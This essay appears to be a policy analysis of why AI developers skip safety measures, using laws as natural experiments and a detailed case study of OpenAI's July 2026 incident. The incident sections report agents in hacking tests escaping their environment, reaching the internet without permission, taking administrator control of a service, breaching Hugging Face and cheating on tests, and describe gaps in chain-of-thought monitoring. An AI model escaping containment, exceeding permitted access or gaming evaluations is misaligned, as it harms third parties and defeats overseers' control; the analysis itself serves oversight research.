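Employees already write about their employers on review sites such as Glassdoor. Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang used these reviews in *Tone at the Bottom* (2022) to measure the risk of corporate misconduct. They found that the text of the reviews improved predictions of misconduct, even when they controlled for what outsiders could already observe, such as a company's size and past violations. Employees apparently notice the conditions that lead to misconduct and mention them without meaning to blow the whistle.

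An outsider could use the same approach to watch for warning signs at AI developers, such as increasing complaints about rushed launches. But a method that works across many companies may not work for the handful that build the most capable models. It is often legal not to adopt a voluntary safety measure, so that choice wouldn't appear in the records of misconduct used to develop such a method. People choose whether to post a review, and a company can encourage its happier staff to post. Reviews also tend to describe working conditions, not decisions about particular safety measures.

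## What do new laws and other outside changes reveal about the reasons?

Employees can only guess what their leaders would have done if every rival had faced the same rule, but when a legislature imposes such a rule, outsiders can watch how the company responds. This is a natural experiment, in which outside conditions change one possible reason and leave the others roughly as they were. If the company then adopts the safety measure, that reason was probably what had been stopping it. If it doesn't, something else must have been enough to stop it.

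### What a developer's response can show

Suppose a new law makes every developer log its staff's use of unreleased models and fines those that don't. A developer that has a working system a month later probably never lacked the people to build one. A developer that had always wanted the logs, and feared only falling behind rivals, should support the law and build a system that works rather than the cheapest one that would pass inspection. A developer that pays the fine year after year, although compliance would cost less, must object to the measure itself, perhaps because it doubts that logging works or opposes it on principle.

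Laws rarely change only one thing. A law that requires logging puts a developer's rivals under the same burden, but it also adds a fine and makes someone at the company think about logging. Compliance alone doesn't show which of these changes led the developer to comply, so we also need to look at what developers do where the fine is too small to influence them.

### Difference-in-differences

Developers also change their practices for reasons unrelated to a law. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the change among developers the law affects with the change among those it doesn't. For example, a law might require 10 developers to publish a safety framework and exempt 10 others.

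| | Publish before the law | Publish after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +40 points |
| Uncovered developers | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +10 points |

The uncovered developers read the same news and faced the same public pressure, so their rise of 10 points is a guess at how much the covered developers would have risen without the law. Subtracting it from the covered developers' rise of 40 points gives an estimated effect of 30 percentage points. The covered developers started higher, but that doesn't matter if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

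The method works best with large groups. In a 1994 study, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which hadn't. There are far fewer AI developers. In the invented example, five developers start publishing, and four of them are under the law. If the law had no effect and those five were a random pick from the 12 that hadn't yet published, at least four would be under the law about 5% of the time. At least three would be under it about 31% of the time, so a single company's decision can change the conclusion.

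Companies may also act before a law takes effect. If two covered developers publish in December because of a January deadline, a researcher whose first count is in December will find that 7 of 10 have published, instead of 5. The estimated effect then falls from 30 points to 10. Companies may instead hold back if they expect the law not to last. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect three weeks later.

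A law is also less of an outside change if companies helped to shape it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". A California State Senate press release on behalf of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, describes the bill as codifying developers' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". That phrase implies that competition stops companies from keeping such commitments. But if the law mostly requires what the largest companies already do, their compliance can't show whether that is true.

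Lobbying adds to this problem by removing the duties that companies most dislike. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Amendments recorded by the California State Assembly removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and required only large developers to have a framework. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, required outside audits, but SB 53 does not, so we can't learn from SB 53 how developers would have responded to an audit requirement.

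Finally, a company can comply on paper without changing anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

### Seven frameworks in two weeks

Before any law required frameworks, the developers had set themselves a deadline. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later, as METR reports. They had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the developers' frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, with dates. Seven of the twelve developers known to have a framework (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) published one or a draft between 3 and 17 February 2025.

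These seven companies evidently had people who could write a framework, and they seem to have needed a deadline. Inattention or low priority is a more likely explanation for their earlier delay than fear of rivals, because a company gives up little advantage by publishing a document, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs in 2023. But eight of the 20 companies that made the promise still had no published framework in December 2025, and missing the deadline carried no penalty.

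### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must have a framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and give its staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from its own use of its models every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

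The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine for a violation at $1 million and lets only the attorney general sue for it. For a company just large enough to have these duties, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer could refuse to comply at little cost, so even open refusal would be weak evidence of a strong objection.

SB 53 could hardly have increased the number of published frameworks. Zhu's collection from September 2026 covers the same twelve developers that had published one before the law took effect. We therefore need to look for any effect in what the frameworks contain. Zhu compared each commitment across successive versions and judged whether each material change weakened or strengthened it. The table shows the revisions he analysed that developers published after the law took effect.

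| Developer and date of revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

After the law, 72% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 78% before it. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. New commitments rose from about a quarter of all material changes to 43%, but nearly half of those made after the law were Meta's. Without Meta, that share is about a third.

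These figures can't show how much of the change the law caused. Naver, a South Korean company, is probably the only one SB 53 doesn't cover, and one company is too few for a comparison group. Zhu himself writes that there are too few revisions to support a causal claim. He also used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and nobody else checked the classifications by hand. There is still no proper causal study of SB 53.

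Even a larger sample would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 weakened one possible reason for promising little and strengthened another. It put large rivals under the same duties, so a company that had been afraid to promise more than its rivals should now be willing to promise more. But it also let the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which should lead a company afraid of lawsuits to promise less. If some companies promised more and others less, the average could stay the same.

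Developers show some signs of caution about enforceable promises. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to list the security audits the company planned, including sampling-based checks and tests by well-known outside experts. According to Zhu, Anthropic moved this commitment into its compliance framework, the document it wrote for legal purposes, which says more vaguely that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Lawyers' worries about specific promises would explain the change, but so would an effort to shorten the document, and Anthropic's explanation of the revision doesn't mention the change.

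Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its change log that this was to align "with regulatory obligations". Fear of rivals can hardly explain the change, since those rivals were coming under new duties at the time. The change also saved Microsoft too little to have mattered much. Most likely somebody at Microsoft adopted the legal minimum as the standard. If so, the rules led a company that had been doing more than they required to do slightly less.

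xAI responded quickly. It published a new version of its framework on 30 December 2025, three months after the governor signed the law and two days before it took effect. That counts against any claim that xAI lacked the staff to produce one, though not against a shortage of staff to carry it out. In June 2026 it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty, the one its coding model had exceeded the previous year, with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

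Zhu found no public explanation from xAI for the June revision. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish a justification within 30 days, but doesn't define the term. If xAI published nothing, it may have broken the law or decided that the revision wasn't material. The second position is hard to defend, because 24 of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. So far, xAI's response looks more like compliance on paper than relief that the law also binds its rivals.

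Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around 1 October 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) doesn't say which law OpenAI may have broken. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

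More evidence will come from duties that were new to developers, such as regular assessments of internal risk. But those assessments go to the state, not the public, so outsiders will have to rely on what officials release. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, point out that California still has to settle basic matters, including how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. A company that writes a vague framework today may be testing how little the state will accept, or not yet know what the state wants.

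### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on everyone who sells general-purpose AI models there, and stricter duties on the makers of the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed all three chapters that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

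A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta therefore refused one way of proving compliance, which is much less than refusing the safety measures. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Meta refused because the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it would hold back AI in Europe.

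Fear of rivals is an unlikely reason for Meta's refusal. Its main American competitors signed within weeks, so signing no longer meant accepting a burden that they had escaped, though Meta may have preferred to leave that burden to them. A general objection to written safety promises is also unlikely, because nine months later Meta added 57 commitments to its own framework, more than any other developer in the table. But the revision also loosened the framework's instruction for models with a high level of risk, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

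Kaplan's two reasons remain, and they lead to different predictions. If legal uncertainty was decisive, Meta should become more willing to sign as the Commission clarifies what the code means. If Meta thinks the code goes too far, clarification won't help, but fewer requirements would.

xAI explained its partial signature by saying that it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". Its choice counts somewhat against the claim by a former employee that Elon Musk regards safety as censorship, since safety was the one chapter xAI accepted. But that chapter is mainly about catastrophes such as biological attacks and loss of control. Someone who dislikes limits on what a chatbot may say about politics could sign it without giving up that objection. The signature was also cheap, because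 the Act imposes similar duties on xAI anyway.

xAI's later conduct is more revealing. The criteria that replaced its limit on dishonesty refer to "systemic risk", the AI Act's own term, and xAI introduced them about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It seems to have been writing with European regulators in mind, yet the result is harder for an outsider to check than the number it replaced.

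Comparing Meta with the companies that signed the code wouldn't measure the code's effect, because each company chose whether to sign. Those that signed may have done so because they already met most of the requirements. Mistral signed but has no published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories have to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public can't see. The lack of a published framework therefore doesn't show that Mistral broke its promise.

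Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Because a developer that keeps refusing to comply now risks such a large fine, its refusal would be stronger evidence of real doubts or principled objections. But the powers are only a few months old, and nobody appears to have published a study of how signatories and non-signatories have behaved under them.

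### Where the rules stop

With so few companies, comparing activities within one company can be more useful than comparing companies. A law often covers one kind of work and exempts another. The same leaders face the same rivals in both, and the same engineers could apply the same measure.

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on sale. An unreleased model that breaks into another company during an internal test therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. In aviation, he notes, independent investigators also cover accidents on test flights.

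Suppose such a law applies to customers' use of a company's models but not to its internal tests. After the law takes effect, the company's monitoring rises from 60% to 90% of customer use and from 20% to 25% of internal tests. Subtracting the 5-point rise in internal tests from the 30-point rise in customer use gives an estimated effect of 25 points. This pattern would fit a company that had held back on monitoring because of the cost until it faced a fine. A company that thought the monitors useless would be unlikely to keep them on in 25% of its internal tests, where the law doesn't require them.

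This comparison is fair only if the exempt work is similar to the covered work, and it often isn't. For example, testers may have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The two kinds of work can also affect each other. Engineers who build a monitor for customers may extend it to internal tests because that takes little extra work, which makes the law's effect look smaller than it was. Or managers may move risky work into the exempt part of the business, which makes the effect look larger.

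A gap in safety measures can also match the limits of what a law covers by coincidence. Anthropic ran its weapons filters for customers but not on its contractor platforms. This gap began in May 2025, before the EU's duties applied to general-purpose models in August and before California passed SB 53, so the limits of those laws can't have caused it, even though it looks as if the company applied the filters only where an outside authority might check. Those limits may help to explain why nobody looked there later.

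California's rules are broader than the EU's in one respect, because a developer's framework must cover its internal use of its models. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the threshold for reporting an incident. Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it.

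Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security. A company held back by competition would make such a request. But OpenAI made it after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. By then it had to improve its monitoring whatever the law said, so a mandate would add more to its rivals' costs than to its own. The same request a year earlier would have been much better evidence that competition had been the obstacle.

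It is also not clear that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed, but Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. If OpenAI opposed the stricter SB 1047 and later supported strengthening the milder SB 53, that is less of a reversal, and the company could have held a consistent view of how much regulation is reasonable.

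### Laws and agreements that could provide better tests

Illinois has passed Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A developer that refused audits only because its rivals had none should accept them much more readily once every covered company needs them. One that fears what auditors would find would probably look for a lenient firm or restrict what the auditors can see. A shortage of qualified auditors would delay every company, so delay alone wouldn't show reluctance.

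Developers can respond to a law before it takes effect, which will complicate this test. Illinois passed its law before Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges on embedded evaluators in September 2026. Those companies may have been preparing for audits they would soon need anyway, in which case the pledges were a smaller concession than they seemed. Researchers should therefore record what each developer was doing before the bill passed, not just before it takes effect.

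New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers many of the same companies as California's SB 53, so few developers will be subject to only one of the laws, and comparing measures would be more useful than comparing developers. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. If a company reports incidents to New York within 72 hours, we will know that it could have told California sooner. If it also starts reporting to California that quickly, habit or convenience probably explains its earlier slowness.

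An agreement among developers could test whether fear of rivals is the real reason better than any of these laws. In September 2026 the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, with outside verification. Such an agreement would change what each developer could expect from its rivals without necessarily exposing it to fines. If companies that blame rivalry still declined to slow down under verified terms, their explanation would be much harder to believe. If they never agreed, we would need to know who rejected which terms, since a company can sincerely want an agreement and still distrust the one on offer.

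### Did DeepSeek's R1 change safety practice?

While a law that binds every developer reduces the fear of losing ground, a rival's success increases it. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding, and let anyone download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. If developers leave safety measures unused because they fear rivals, American developers should have become less careful after R1's release, particularly those whose products it most threatened.

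Some evidence fits. Sam Altman wrote within days that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", a clear statement that a rival had affected its launch dates. The insiders' complaints about shorter safety tests at OpenAI and the company's clause on lowering its safeguards in response to a rival both date from April 2025.

None of this shows that R1 caused a change in safety practice. We can't tell from an earlier launch date which tests, if any, the company skipped. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception for cases where rivals act recklessly in October 2024, before R1 existed. Testing may also have been getting shorter for years as developers released models more often. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. A company that became less careful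 that spring might have been responding to that change in federal policy.

The dates can even support the opposite conclusion. Between two and four weeks after R1 appeared, seven developers published safety frameworks. The obvious cause was the Paris summit deadline, but someone who looked only at the timing could argue that competition from DeepSeek had made the industry more careful.

There is no proper causal study of R1's effect on safety. A useful one would need the number of days each developer spent testing each model before and after January 2025. It would compare the change in testing time between developers whose main business R1 threatened and other developers, such as those that earn most of their money elsewhere. If the threatened developers shortened their tests by much more, fear of rivals would be the most likely reason, and messages from those weeks could confirm it. Developers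 have the testing dates and the messages, and an embedded evaluator could ask for both.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until January 2027 offers a smaller test in the other direction. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been leaving measures unused because they fear falling behind, a six-week delay at a leading rival gives them some room to adopt a few. They might reasonably wait until someone confirms that Anthropic has stopped. If an evaluator confirms it and the two companies use the time only to get further ahead, fear of falling behind will be a less convincing explanation for the measures they still leave unused.

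## Why did OpenAI's reasoning monitors not cover the tests behind the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a separate system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The monitoring might have exposed the agents sooner.

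Few cases in which a developer did not adopt a safety measure have left so much evidence. OpenAI has published its own account, employees have described internal emails to a newspaper, the company has since changed its policy, and California is suing it. The main evidence missing is a survey of the staff who knew about the decision.

### Does the need to measure capability explain the gap?

OpenAI's official account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), acknowledges that the company had not extended the safeguards on its released products to all its internal evaluations. OpenAI already used reasoning monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". There was a strong case for monitoring these tests, because they gave capable models tools,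 weaker safeguards than customers' versions have and, in some cases, far more time to reason.

OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. This is a good reason to remove safeguards that block or steer a model. If a filter stops a model halfway through an attack, the testers can't tell whether the model could have finished it. Instructions to stay within bounds also affect the result. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such a test.

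A monitor that only observes reads what the model has written and alerts a person, so the model's score stays the same unless that person stops the test. Monitoring might even have made these results more accurate, because many of the agents were trying to cheat, and a score obtained by cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task.

A monitor that looks for hostile intentions might still raise constant alarms during a hacking test, because the model is supposed to plan attacks. That would be a reason to doubt how well the monitor works, but not to think that it distorts the test's results. OpenAI had also warned, in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), that penalising a model for its "bad thoughts" leads it to hide its intentions. That is a reason for care during training, when penalties change the model. A test that only measures the model doesn't carry this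 risk, and OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs anyway.

OpenAI said it disabled safeguards in general, and removed the filters that block hacking in particular, to measure capability. It never gave that reason for leaving the monitors off. About the monitors, it wrote only that its efforts had "historically" focused on internal coding and not on research workloads, which describes the gap without explaining it. Calling the capability reason a pretext would therefore be a mistake, because it is a sound reason for removing the filters, though it explains little about why the monitors did not cover the tests.

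The outside investigation does not fill this gap either. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They could study how the agents behaved in that period, but not find out who had decided, months earlier, what the monitors should cover.

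### The warnings of May and June

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the breach. Their responses are some evidence of how seriously the company took the danger and who told whom. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The leaders who handled the July incidents didn't grasp what this meant |
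| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

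Inattention alone doesn't easily explain the decision of 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also highlights, because people looked at the problem and let the test continue. They presumably thought that the risk was small or that the alert didn't justify stopping a test. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone was thinking about a release date. The quick restart in July is just as ambiguous, since OpenAI could have resumed within days either because it was in a hurry or because it thought it had fixed the problem.

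Poor internal communication fits the warning of late May better. One team had seen the behaviour, but the people in charge of the response in July didn't understand its significance. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says OpenAI first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue", which may explain why. A security team will repair a compromised service, while a team that studies misalignment might ask why the agents were cooperating and want to read their reasoning. If OpenAI's staff also saw the earlier warnings as security problems, they may never have thought to suggest extending the monitors.

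These warnings also affect how much we should expect from monitoring. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in June might have missed more. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the test continued after an alert reached the staff on duty. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

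None of this explains why the monitors were missing. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its response, and a full account of that review could help.

### The emails about monitoring

The New York Times published the most direct evidence on 29 September 2026. It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the full article, and The Straits Times reprinted its opening as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), so all three count as one source.

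If the report is accurate, it is much better evidence than anything OpenAI has said since, because the executives gave their reason while the decision was still open. The exchange would also show that someone raised the matter with the people who could act, which would rule out the simplest form of inattention.

Nobody has published the emails, so outsiders can't check whether the executives gave other reasons. The reporters viewed messages in which the employees described their worries, but the article doesn't make clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or relied on the employees' account of it. The sources are anonymous, and people whose warnings weren't heeded may remember the reply as worse than it was. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, so it has an interest in publishing an unflattering story. But inventing an exchange that OpenAI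 could easily disprove would be a large risk.

The word "monitored" is also ambiguous. The employees may have meant chain-of-thought monitors, network security, or closer human supervision. Two of the article's sources said colleagues had complained for months about the lack of monitoring and about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, which suggests that the complaints covered more than one measure.

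Another difficulty is that the model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A release schedule could explain why OpenAI hurried its tests of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did become a product. But it could explain the research model's tests only if OpenAI ran both sets of tests under the same arrangements. That is plausible, because both models took the same hacking test, but the article doesn't establish it.

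OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI continued to improve its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some development. The article reports no denial of the exchange, but this is only slight evidence that its account is accurate, because companies often decline to discuss internal emails. OpenAI could show whether the account is accurate by publishing the whole thread.

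The rest of the article gives some support to inattention as an explanation. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report made no progress in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, who all responded. No model release depended on the report, so schedule pressure seems a less likely cause of the delay than the report not reaching the right people. OpenAI may have missed the need for monitors in the same way, but the emails, if genuine, show that at least one warning reached the company's leadership.

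There is much less direct evidence of rivalry. Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at the security firm Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI had focused more on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure, but this was an outsider's impression. In the employees' accounts, the executives talked about releasing models on time and didn't mention a competitor. Robinson also complains of speed in an essay on leaving OpenAI, but doesn't show that rivals caused it.

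### What OpenAI did after the breach

By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it also required monitoring of everyday internal use with tools. OpenAI adopted these new requirements about five weeks after it connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. In an earlier statement quoted by KQED, a Californian broadcaster, OpenAI listed "monitoring during internal testing" among the things it needed to strengthen.

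The speed of the response suggests that OpenAI had no long-term inability to build the monitors, since it already had a working system and people who understood it. But it doesn't show that the work would have been easy before the breach. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, devoted significantly more computing power to monitoring, and delayed some research until the new controls were ready. A manager who asked for a fraction of these resources in the spring might well have been told that no staff were available.

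OpenAI wrote that its work after the breach had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". That statement covers the whole response, including training pauses and new barriers around its test environments, so we can't tell how much of this was due to monitoring. But it makes the executives' reported answer more believable, because stronger safeguards evidently could slow the company down.

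Like most large accidents, the breach is a poor natural experiment because it changed several possible reasons at once. We would expect OpenAI to adopt the rule afterwards if it had held back because of its schedule, a belief that the risk was small, or inattention. Its adoption is also compatible with fear of rivals, but OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors, so that fear can't have ruled out adoption entirely.

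*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI dated 29 October 2026, describes a system with several layers. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, simple classifiers first check a model's internal activity, and slower, more expensive reviewers then examine what the classifiers flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. This design saves computing power, which suggests that the computing power needed to read everything was a real consideration, particularly for tests like those in July, in which some agents reasoned at enormous length.

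Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier training runs and evaluations. According to Diario TI's more precise summary, coverage was complete for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI claimed to cover only most of the work with models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier product. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to belong to the second group, so it would be useful to know what OpenAI had left out. By 18 November, OpenAI claimed to monitor all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

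OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. The real escape that led to OpenAI's September training pause is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. Monitoring works well enough to be worth having, but the Times reports that OpenAI's later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time.

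### What the California lawsuit adds

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames the breach on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is only limited support for the schedule explanation, because Bonta makes the allegation on "information and belief", the usual phrase for claims that a plaintiff has yet to prove.

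Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. His office has therefore probably not seen the emails that the Times described, and he may be relying on press reports. He alleges that OpenAI "deliberately" leaves out protections when it experiments with its models. OpenAI agrees that it deliberately left out the filters, to measure capability, but that doesn't show that the absence of monitors was also deliberate. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warnings before the breach, but he doesn't say which.

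The California attorney general's most useful new claim is that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those cases came before July and the company's leaders knew about them, it would be hard to believe that they thought an escape unlikely. If OpenAI found most of the cases afterwards, by reviewing its records, that would suggest inattention instead. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major developer has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it doesn't explain why the monitors didn't cover the tests.

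### Which reason was strongest?

Pressure to keep to a release schedule is the best-supported reason, though the evidence for it is only moderate. It is the only reason executives reportedly gave at the time, and it also explains why OpenAI left the monitoring gap open after people who understood it gave a warning.

A belief that the risk was small ranks close behind the schedule as an explanation, and the two probably worked together. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its test environment and trusted them. Its leaders knew that the models could hack, since the tests were meant to check that, but they seem not to have expected the models to get out. If they had thought an escape likely, they would have had good reason to accept a delay, even if they cared only about the company. If the deadline and the false confidence did work together, removing either might have been enough to get the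 monitors switched on, and both count as operative reasons.

Inattention and poor communication rank third among the reasons the gap lasted, but they may well have caused it in the first place. OpenAI built up its monitoring around internal coding, and there is no sign that anyone deliberately excluded hacking tests at that stage. Once executives were told about the gap, they may have left it open because they didn't want to lose time. The warning of late May then failed to reach people who might have reconsidered.

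Fear of rivals ranks below these three. It could easily be why the schedule mattered so much, but nothing in the emails as reported shows this.

A lack of staff or expertise is less likely still. OpenAI had the monitors and the people to run them, but extending them to large research workloads may have needed engineers who were busy elsewhere. Anselm Küsters, who doubts that reasoning monitors offer much practical protection, argues that spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is very different from raising useful alerts across millions. OpenAI linked its monitors to a round-the-clock staff paging system only after the breach, so it had lacked part of what it needed.

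Doubt that monitoring works is the least likely reason. In its 2025 paper on misbehaviour, OpenAI called monitoring possibly "one of few tools" for overseeing superhuman models. That December, it wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Another OpenAI post from before the breach, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, calls monitoring "an effective way" to detect misalignment in training and in use. Such praise is easy to give, and the researchers who wrote it may not have decided what to monitor. But OpenAI was also paying to run the monitors on much of its other work. The only doubt that remains plausible is a narrower one, that the monitors would produce too many false alarms in hacking tests.

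There is no available evidence that OpenAI objected to monitoring on ideological grounds or feared liability. Monitoring would not have created the first record of what the agents did, because OpenAI already kept their transcripts.

This order depends heavily on the emails. Without them, the belief that the risk was small would rank first and inattention second, because OpenAI's own account of the warnings supports both. Schedule would then be little more than a reasonable guess. Further disclosures could also change the order.

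| If it turned out that... | The leading explanation would be |
|---|---|
| the employees' emails were about some other kind of monitoring | Belief that the risk was small, or inattention |
| executives had tied the release date to a competitor's launch | Fear of rivals |
| executives had expected an escape and gone ahead anyway | Schedule alone, with little weight on harm to others |
| an earlier trial had swamped staff with false alarms | Doubt that the monitors work in hacking tests |
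| a team had asked to extend the monitors and found no engineers free | Lack of staff |

The lawsuit is the most likely source of such evidence, because California can demand the emails and question the executives under oath. The most useful documents would be the whole thread with the two employees and any plan written before the breach that listed which work the monitors should cover and why.
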